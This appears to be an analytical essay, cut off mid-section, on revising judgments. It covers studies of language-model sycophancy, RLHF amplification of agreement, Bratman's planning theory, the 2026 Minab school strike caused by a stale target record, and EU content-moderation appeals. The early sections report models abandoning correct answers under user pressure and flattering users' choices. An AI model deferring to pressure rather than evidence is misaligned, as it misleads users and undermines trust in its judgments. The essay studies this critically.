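If a nurse tells an overly compliant model only that its classification of a building is wrong, the model may waver but probably won't arrive at the correct one. If the nurse says the building is a clinic, the model will probably agree, but it might agree just as readily with someone who says it is a barracks.

Tran's models are small and fairly old. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning switched off. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer three times, more directly each time. On plain facts, the models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they adopted it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48% when refuting it required combining 12 or 16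 clues.

Only a minority of these concessions involved a model abandoning something it knew. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not reliably solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. When Yang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reason at maximum effort, neither adopted a wrong answer to any reasoning problem. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments, such as appeals to authority or popularity, worked no better than plain repetition. Of the final concessions, 84% first appeared after the first push.

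This is reassuring if the worry is that current models will agree to anything, but less reassuring about stale classifications, because extra reasoning solves a problem only when the prompt contains all the necessary information. A model that has only an old record and a confident user's claim cannot work out whether a building is still a depot. Models also endorsed the user's choice in 77% of conversations about personal decisions, where there was no correct answer to check.

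### How training on approval could cause this

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose which of two replies to the same message they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters like agreement, the assistant learns to agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes evidence of this tendency from Sharma and colleagues, who found that replies matching the user's views were more likely to be chosen in existing preference data.

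The preference need not be strong. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over an otherwise equally good one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the standard mathematical model of this training, the best-scoring assistant satisfies:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × 1.5^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise 58-fold, and an assistant that used to agree 10% of the time now agrees about 86% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training usually stops short of the optimum and raters also care about accuracy. But the example shows how a mild bias in the raters can become a strong one in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification.

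*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews literature that fits this account. In that literature, training of this kind made models yield more under sustained pushback, while larger size and reasoning training made them yield less. The account is also compatible with contextual inertia, because a model can keep its own answer while nobody objects and drop it too quickly when somebody does, as the DeepMind experiment on opposing advice found.

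### Why plans should resist reconsideration

Everything so far shows that giving way can be harmful, but the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a reason to think that some resistance to change is also useful in itself. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treated intentions as parts of larger plans, which people fill in as they go along. Planning ahead spares people from working everything out at the moment of action. It also lets them coordinate with others and with their later selves, but both benefits disappear if the plans keep changing.

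Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the example of a traveller who has decided to fly home on Sunday and must now choose how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine clashes with meeting a friend, which leaves a taxi or the bus. The traveller's spouse has also arranged to be there when the flight lands. Reopening the decision about the flight would put all of this in doubt.

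Bratman draws a surprising conclusion: it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that you would reasonably have dropped if you had stopped to think again. Suppose you arrive at a theatre and find that the tickets cost more than you expected. Perhaps a fresh comparison would now favour the piano concert you had decided against. But the comparison takes time, and it may upset other arrangements. Roughly speaking, reconsidering is worthwhile only if:

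chance that you change the plan × benefit of changing it > cost of reconsidering

Nobody can stop to work out every time whether to reconsider a plan, so people mostly rely on habits. Bratman considers it reasonable not to reconsider if the habit behind it serves the person well enough in the long run. But he thinks people must reconsider if they come to believe that the plan is impossible, or if changing it would obviously be worth the trouble. He makes an exception to the second rule for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgment. Someone facing a skilled persuader arguably has such a reason, since the case for changing course may look obvious only because of the persuader's skill.

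*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. By default, the agent ignores any option that conflicts with its existing plans. A separate mechanism, the filter override, detects a few kinds of problem or opportunity that justify reconsidering those plans.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a broken display. If Rosie arrives to find that somebody has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a new tube. If the old tube is repairable, a long comparison might show that repair is slightly better, but Rosie could have finished the replacement in that time and moved on to the next job. The designer cannot avoid both kinds of mistake, because making the override less sensitive saves Rosie from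 pointless deliberation but increases the risk of missing an easy fix like turning the contrast knob.

### Bold and cautious agents

Experiments can help determine how firm an agent should be. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated grid in which a robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses a simpler version to compare policies for reconsidering plans. A "bold" agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, a "cautious" agent reconsiders at every step, and a third type reconsiders after a fixed number of steps.

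Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time reopening decisions that were still sound. Cautious agents did better when it changed very fast, because they could give up on a hole that had vanished or switch to a new one, while bold agents carried on with plans that no longer made sense. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), objects that "bold" is a flattering word and calls these agents "stubborn".

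The time needed for planning also matters. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) compared the two policies on a 20-by-20 grid where making a plan took zero, one, two or four time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent was ahead until the rate of change reached about 28, on a scale that ran to 80, after which the cautious agent was ahead. When each plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most, because it stopped to plan again after every move.

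Schut and Wooldridge's main contribution was an agent that chose for itself when to reconsider. Earlier designers had fixed the policy in advance, which works badly if they don't know how fast the world will change. The new agent kept going as long as:

distance to its target hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

If the target is 8 steps away and the average distance is 10, one new hole makes the right-hand side 10, and the agent carries on. Two new holes make it 5, and the agent reconsiders. An agent close to its target therefore reconsiders only after more new holes appear than an agent far from its target would need.

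When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer actions. It became less committed to its plans as the world changed faster. More surprisingly, it also became less committed as planning got slower, because more could change while it was making a plan.

Cariani doubts that the rule measures the value of reconsidering very well. For example, it leaves out how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. Cariani would rather have the agent reconsider whenever an alternative looks much better on some feature that takes almost no effort to check. Any such trigger will make mistakes, because one that fired exactly when deliberation would change the plan would make deliberation unnecessary.

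How firmly a system should hold to a classification depends on how quickly the facts change and how hard they are to check. An organisation might sensibly leave a record of a mountain's height alone for decades but recheck the use of a building in a war zone before every decision.

These arguments do not justify holding on to a false belief, however. Bratman's theory concerns intentions, and Schut and Wooldridge's agent updates its beliefs at every step before it decides whether to reconsider its plans, so the firmness applies only to plans. Neither supports an analyst who refuses to believe new photographs of a depot. Schut and Wooldridge's experiments show what an agent loses by stopping to reconsider. They do not test resistance to persuasion, because the agents could see the whole grid accurately and no one lied to them.

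In practice, though, a classification often works like a plan. Other people rely on it, and reopening it takes time they could spend on something else. That is a reason to be selective about when to recheck it, but not to ignore the result of a recheck.

### Resisting pressure without resisting evidence

A system that revises on demand can be talked out of a correct judgment, so willingness to change is not a virtue by itself. Suppose a model makes 1,000 judgments and gets 900 right. Users object to 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, which means 40 justified objections and 45 unjustified ones. A model that gave in every time would correct at most 40 errors and create 45 new ones, ending with at least five more errors than it started with.

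With these invented figures, an objection cuts the chance that a judgment is right from 90% to 53%, so ignoring it would also be wrong. The sensible response is to become less confident and look for more evidence. In most experiments on bare disagreement, the simulated user objects whether or not the answer is right, so the objection carries no information. But a model can't know that, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable, though switching to another answer is harder to defend.

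People who want models to revise more readily can therefore accept most of the case for firmness. Their reply is that resisting pressure and resisting evidence are separate dispositions, and that a good system needs only the first. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns this into two conditions:

- Pressure independence: adding an assertion of authority, with the evidence unchanged, leaves the probabilities of the model's answers the same.
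- Evidence responsiveness: changing the evidence, with the pressure unchanged, alters those probabilities.

A model that ignores everybody meets the first condition and fails the second. The second condition is weak, because a model could meet it by changing its judgment in the wrong direction or by far too little. A stricter version would compare the model's change with the change Bayes' rule implies.

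*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a user's mere opinion turns a right answer wrong and how often a note containing real evidence turns a wrong answer right. As its title indicates, training that reduces the first can also reduce the second. The persuasion study left this possibility open when it fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to near-perfect firmness.

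A model may also be firm for bad reasons. Across eight models and three studies of moral reasoning, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that resistance to a view depended on factors such as how far the view was from the model's own, whether the model already held a position, and how many others disagreed. None of these is good evidence that a view is wrong.

It is not yet clear how separate the two dispositions are. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests whether models defer to users for the same reason they accept other statements in a prompt. Its experiments attribute the same false claim to different sources and vary whether the user will see the answer. If models treated all sources alike, yielding to users would be part of a general habit of believing what they read, and developers would find it hard to remove the yielding without damaging the broader habit.

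Tran's results lend some support to this possibility, since the small models followed a supplied answer whether or not the user also said that they were wrong. The newer models that Yang and colleagues tested are more encouraging. When they held firm on the easier puzzles, they often quoted the clue that contradicted the user. They could distinguish pressure from evidence because they could check the user's claim against the clues. A model that has only an undated database entry has nothing to check a claim against, so neither firmness nor flexibility will make its judgment reliable.

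## The view that records and procedures fail, not the reasoner: the Minab school strike

The first two views concern how a reasoner treats new evidence, but on the third view, the reasoner often never receives any. Someone made a sound judgment years ago and entered it in a database, other people have relied on it since, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to check it again before acting. A brilliant analyst and a mediocre one would make the same mistake because both would start from the same entry.

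Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm in war, takes roughly this position. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Lewis has found that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. Lewis thinks AI that merely copies the existing process can speed up such errors. He cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

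The fullest recent case is an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

### The strike and the inquiry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. It was a Saturday, a working day in Iran, and lessons had begun. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, says between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

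Reports disagree on the death toll. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars, a research group, has published victims' names and ages and counts more than 100 schoolchildren killed (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Reports also disagree on how many missiles hit the school. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, says two, while Just Security says three. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes one direct hit on the school and at least six on the naval base next door.

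A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the US government has not publicly accepted this, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon announced a full investigation in March. According to members of Congress, the officer in charge submitted a first version of the report in April to Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Much of the story therefore rests on publicly checkable satellite images and on accounts from anonymous officials that outsiders cannot verify.

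### How the entry outlasted the facts

The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It was a lawful military target then, so the original classification was right. Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the building probably joined a list of fixed targets that the US has compiled over decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the database of potential targets.

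The building was later separated from the base, between 2013 and 2016 according to Just Security, which drew on reporting by *The New York Times*. The changes in that period included a new fence, the removal of the watchtowers, three public entrances, a sports field on the asphalt, and blue and pink paint on the walls. Gizmodo notes that NBC News placed the split about 15 years ago, while the images Torpey describes suggest the work was finished by 2017. On any of these dates, the school had been separate from the base for about nine years or more when the missiles hit it.

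The change was public. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings. Parents, teachers and neighbours all knew what the building was but, like the nurse at the imaginary clinic, had no way to correct the record. It was in an American database, and they presumably had no idea that it needed correcting.

An American analyst also noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the evidence was inside the organisation but did not inform the judgment. *The Los Angeles Times* reported the note, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its account. People reviewed the building several times over the years without updating its entry.

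The loss of the analyst's note was part of a wider problem. At least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy probably got even less attention than most subjects, because the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, as The New York Times (2026) reported.

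As war approached, the DIA's old coding went to Central Command, where officers reportedly used it to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images or intelligence. According to Just Security, American military doctrine requires target data to be current, and officers are supposed to review all sources of intelligence instead of accepting a label from a database.

However, *The Decoder* describes target vetting, the procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, as optional. If both accounts are right, officers had a duty to verify the target but could skip the procedure designed for doing so. A former senior intelligence official told *The Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether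 anyone started vetting them.

In July, CNN reported that the target-development software had warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings, according to three sources. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason, Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

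The warnings seem to have indicated only that the intelligence was old, not that the building had become a school. A commander could have believed every warning and still thought that most of the targets were military, which may well have been true. The right response to such a warning is to check the targets again. At this step, then, the commanders declined to gather evidence after the software had flagged the need for it, rather than failing to act on evidence they already had.

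Checking the targets would not have taken very much work. If there were 1,000 targets and an analyst needed two hours to compare each with recent images and a public map, fifty analysts could have finished in a 40-hour week. These numbers are invented, and skilled analysts may have been scarce. But the US and Israel chose when to start the war, and the base was a fixed site that satellites could photograph at any time. The arguments for leaving plans alone when they are hard to reconsider therefore do little to defend the commanders.

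### What happened after the first missile

The last chance to revise the classification came during the attack. According to Just Security, after the first explosion the principal moved students to a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. It isn't publicly known whether anyone on the American side reassessed the target between impacts, or could have done so in time.

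Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US had hit the school, according to the officials Torpey cites. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. In the third stage, analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said that this review almost always follows a notable strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

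An American official, however, told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed people from outside both Central Command and the agencies that might have been at fault. The official said the delay after April was due to further work needed on failures that went back years. The explanation is plausible, since an agency that maintained the faulty entry is a poor judge of how it became faulty. One of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have happened at once.

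Meanwhile, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews, Cohen's sources said, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. The Minab entry was unlikely to be the only stale one. Satellite images show that a nearby clinic was also walled off between 2022 and 2024, according to Newswav. Central Command staff may have quietly rechecked other old records from the area, but officers without access to the findings would have had a harder time knowing where to start.

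### People or software

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the strike on the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. They rejected the suspicion, common in the first weeks after the strike, that AI had chosen the school. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", selected in advance and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this comparison.

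Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the current system, and even an internet search might have found the school. This is probably right about a system instructed to search. But under the procedure that the sources describe, a reviewer must already suspect a change before anyone runs the comparison that would reveal it. Someone who sees only an old label and one picture has little reason to suspect one.

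The sources were also describing normal practice, and most did not claim to know what had happened in this case. Six months later, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the unreleased inquiry, which Torpey summarises. This account gave a larger role to software, specifically Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery and other intelligence and helps people plan strikes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The system cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

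Those officials said some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag stale records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

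These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it, while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. If so, the fault was a misunderstanding about whether the software or its users were checking the records. Better training or a plain on-screen notice that Maven does not check the age of its data might have corrected it.

A similar misunderstanding can undermine a series of human checks. Five independent reviews that each catch half of all errors would let only about 3% through. But if all five reviewers rely on the same database entry, they will all miss an error in that entry. Just Security makes this point about the military lawyers who take part in targeting. A legal review based on the DIA's stale label could not have found the problem, however careful the lawyer was. People later in the process may trust the target more because so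 many others have approved it. Just Security suggests that Maven could have had the same effect, giving the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence", but officials had said by March that an AI error was unlikely.

Bloomberg's sources also said that the Defense Department's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had been developing a plan to avoid civilian deaths until Trump officials stalled it in 2025. Current and former staff of the programme said that a stronger team could have made a difference, but that nobody can know whether it would have.

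Speed may matter more than either the software or the staffing. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace reduced the time for further confirmation. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. Maven contributes to this problem even if it never makes an error, because a faster tool allows commanders to demand more targets than people can check. But commanders could instead use the hours that Maven saves to check targets more carefully.

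Similar mistakes happened before the military had such tools. In 1999, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Just Security cites this as an example of the known danger in using old target databases without checking that they are current. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to two more recent American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed 10 civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them. Neither is obviously a case of a stale record, but both show that poor verification is an old problem.

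### Where the view fits badly

The records explain how the wrong classification lasted until 2026 better than they explain its final days. The commanders who bypassed the age warnings did so by choice, even though they had reason to doubt the intelligence. Somebody who blames procedures can answer that a good procedure would have stopped them. That answer is fair, but it can excuse almost anyone, because we can always imagine a rule that would have prevented a bad decision.

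The photographs raise another difficulty for this view. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But an image from 2018 already shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are accurate, the old photographs may already have shown a school, and the people who looked at them may have failed to recognise it. In that case they gave the evidence too little weight, which is a failure of reasoning whatever the state of the database.

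Albergotti's sources considered the visible changes subtle, but others found them obvious, including a *Washington Post* reporter who noted that colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Both descriptions could be honest. Murals are easy to spot if you already know that the building is a school, but an analyst who sees "naval facility" at the top of the file may assume that a painted pitch is where sailors exercise. A stale label can affect how people interpret the evidence that should correct it, which makes the record's failure hard to separate from the reasoner's.

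Judging a whole system from its worst known error is also risky. By O'Connor's figures, the US and Israel struck 13,000 targets in the first month. Without an audit of the other targets, we can't tell whether the Minab entry was a rare stale record that a mostly reliable process missed or one of hundreds, most of which led to strikes on empty buildings that nobody investigated.

### What Claude did

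Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven at the time, but reports describe its role differently:

- The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- *The New York Times* reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
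- Albergotti says that language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven, and that they are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.

The word "suggested" could describe several different roles. If Claude summarised the files on 1,000 sites and Maven then ranked them, one reporter might say that Claude had suggested the targets and another that it had only summarised documents. The difference matters because a model that picked the school out of raw satellite images would have made its own classification error, whereas one that accurately summarised an old file would have repeated someone else's.

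Nobody has publicly established that Claude processed anything about the Minab site. Central Command declined to comment in March on whether AI had a role in the strike. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month to ask what Maven and other AI tools had done. The Pentagon had not answered publicly by September.

There is therefore no evidence that contextual inertia or excessive agreeableness in a language model contributed to the strike. A model could have helped only if it had access to the 2019 note or to outside sources, and if someone had asked it to look for contradictions. The military might have had a model with that access but never asked it to. If the Pentagon kept logs of what Claude received and wrote, they would answer many of these questions.

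### The legal duty to revise

Under the laws of war, a target's classification can expire. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective partly by whether destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's former military use is therefore not enough to make it a military objective. The US has not joined the treaty, but Just Security says the relevant provisions are widely recognised as customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty.

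Article 57 sets out the precautions that an attacker must take. Two of them amount to a duty to revise:

- Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.
- Once it is apparent that a target is not military, the attacker must call off the attack or suspend it.

The duty to cancel an attack would achieve little alone, because it applies only once the mistake is apparent, and an attacker who never looked would never have to stop. The duty to verify fills this gap by requiring the attacker to look for the evidence. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked early on whether those responsible for the Minab strike should have known that a school was there, which is a question about verification. The duty to cancel matters most for the period between the first and last missiles.

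What counts as feasible depends on the attacker's time, resources and conditions, so the standard requires less of a pilot under fire than of a planner with months to prepare. Just Security argues that the standard requires target data to be at least reasonably current. It finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with that standard because the site was fixed, easy to observe and visibly a school in unclassified images.

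The Protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object with a normal civilian use, such as a school, is not helping the enemy's military. A stale record can prevent this presumption from being applied, because an officer who reads "naval facility" doesn't know that a school is involved and may feel no doubt. The presumption protects a school only if people recognise it as one, which depends on the verification that failed here.

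Breaking these rules is not necessarily a war crime. Just Security said in March that a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, was unlikely to succeed on the facts then known. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Just Security considered the American offence of dereliction of duty, which covers negligence, a more promising basis for prosecution. But prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when one agency kept the database, an analyst wrote a note in another system, and a third group approved the strike.

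In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey quotes its conclusion that the failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence" and that the US had acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission also rejected the idea that the missiles had missed the base, and concluded that the US had deliberately targeted the school building. That does not imply that anyone knew it was a school. If the record was wrong, we should still expect the missiles to land exactly where planners aimed them.

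The reports of bypassed warnings appeared between the two analyses, and they make recklessness easier to argue but don't settle it. Just Security had said that commanders would probably escape criminal responsibility unless someone had specifically warned them that the site was misclassified. A general warning about old data is weaker than a specific one, so the legal question is how much risk a commander accepts by ignoring it. That depends on how often old records are wrong.

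### More AI as the remedy

The clearest change since the strike has been to Maven, the software that Central Command relied on. Palantir has added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a similar step. By November, Palantir was presenting its products as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Much less is publicly known about whether Central Command has changed its own rules, such as by making target vetting compulsory, because only a few officers have access to the investigation's findings.

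The case for using AI to verify intelligence is fairly strong. The facts needed about Minab were easy to find, but nobody looked. Software can compare every entry with recent images and public maps, including the thousands that no analyst has time to check, and can repeat the comparison the night before a strike. Some targeting experts favour an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing whatever it flags. Such a check would not depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious first.

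Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings. An automated checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the 970 military targets. It would flag 27 civilian buildings and 97 military targets, and miss 3 civilian buildings. Analysts would then have 124 targets to examine instead of 1,000, and if they examined them properly, only 3 civilian buildings would remain on the list.

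But almost four in five of those flags would be false alarms. Hurried commanders who have seen many harmless warnings may well bypass the next one. According to CNN's sources, this happened to the age warnings before the strike. Better warnings would not have changed the outcome if the same people had been free to ignore them. The checker would need a rule that keeps a flagged target off the list until somebody has examined it and signed for the result.

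The targets that the checker misses present a different danger. Some users believed that Maven flagged stale records even before it did. Now that it does, more people will believe this, with better reason, and the three missed buildings will seem safer to strike than they did before the check. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that there will be a risk of relying too much on machines and cutting short human review. He also told *The Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a dying career field in which it was already hard to find people in 2017. If he is right, the military may lack the analysts to examine 124 flagged targets well, let alone 1,000.

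There is little evidence yet that AI has made strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or improved targeting. A rise in deaths does not show that Maven was the cause, because the number and type of strikes also changed. Still, people who propose more AI as a safeguard should be able to show some benefit from the AI already in use. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are of little use for predicting how well the new checks will work, because they are old and because recognising a tank under cloud is much harder than noticing that a map shows a school where a database lists a barracks.

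Another complication is that an enemy can edit public maps. If a Google Maps listing were enough to take a site off a target list, an army could protect its barracks by listing them as primary schools. A listing should therefore prompt a closer review, not determine the outcome, and that review again requires people with time to do it.

The new software also cannot read notes it has no access to. A reviewer could have found the analyst's 2019 remarks without any AI if they had been in the target database. If they were still in a separate system today, an AI checker connected only to the main database would miss them, as everyone else did, although it might find the school by other means. Joining the databases is slow work, and the military has been behind schedule on it for years. It should probably come first because it would help both human and automated reviewers.

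## Do appeals correct wrong judgments about people?

If procedure was the main fault at Minab, a procedure for reviewing judgments should help. Nobody at the school could ask the US military to reconsider its record, but social media users in the European Union can appeal a platform's decisions about them under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. By February 2026 they had appealed 165 million decisions, which makes content moderation a very large test of whether appeals correct bad judgments.

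Appeals on Instagram also test automated judgments. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), software made 86% of Instagram's post removals and 92% of its account terminations in the EU in the first half of 2025. Many of the mistaken decisions were presumably wrong from the start, so they are not stale classifications. But a ban that was fair at first can stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply, and the user then depends on the same appeals.

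### The two routes

Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives users at least six months to complain to the platform itself, free of charge, when it removes or hides a post, suspends an account or stops someone earning money from their content. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to think that the post broke no law or rule, or indicates that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them.

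The article does not specify how much work a person must do on each complaint. Facebook and Instagram decide half of their users' complaints within 0.9 hours, which could still allow for human review. Users filed about 19 million complaints about removed posts and terminated accounts on the two services in six months. If each took two minutes, about 450 people working eight hours a day could have handled them all, and Meta has thousands of reviewers. Still, the law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the Act.

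Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that these bodies' rulings are advisory, so a platform that loses has to engage in good faith but does not have to change anything.

### Why a 30% reversal rate is not a 30% error rate

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The share of all moderation decisions that are wrong may be lower, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

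Here are two invented platforms. Both have perfect reviewers, who reverse every wrong decision that reaches them and no others.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions that users appeal | 200 | 300 |
| Right decisions that users appeal | 475 | 700 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 300 | 2,700 |

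Platform B makes six times as many mistakes as platform A, but both have the same reversal rate. On A, users appeal 40% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. On B, they appeal 10% of each.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If A's reviewers wrongly confirmed half of the 200 bad decisions, its reversal rate would fall to 15%, and it would look like the more accurate platform. A low rate can therefore result from good first decisions or from reviews that repeat the bad ones. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, when they reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube less than 10%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a self-graded error rate. That may be true, but it isn't very close to one, because we can't tell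 from it whether YouTube moderates better than TikTok or corrects a smaller share of its mistakes. The 39% figure also includes shopping sites such as SHEIN, which reversed 93.5% of challenged decisions, so it is a poor guide to judgments about people.

### How many people appeal

Meta's reports make it possible to estimate the share of decisions that users appeal. The table combines the Instagram report with the matching Facebook report (Meta, 2025) and covers the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concern decisions made before that period.

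| | Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts removed | 14.3 million | 10.4% | 37% | 3.9% |
| Facebook posts removed | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Instagram accounts terminated | 43.7 million | 27% | 39% | 10.5% |
| Facebook accounts terminated | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |

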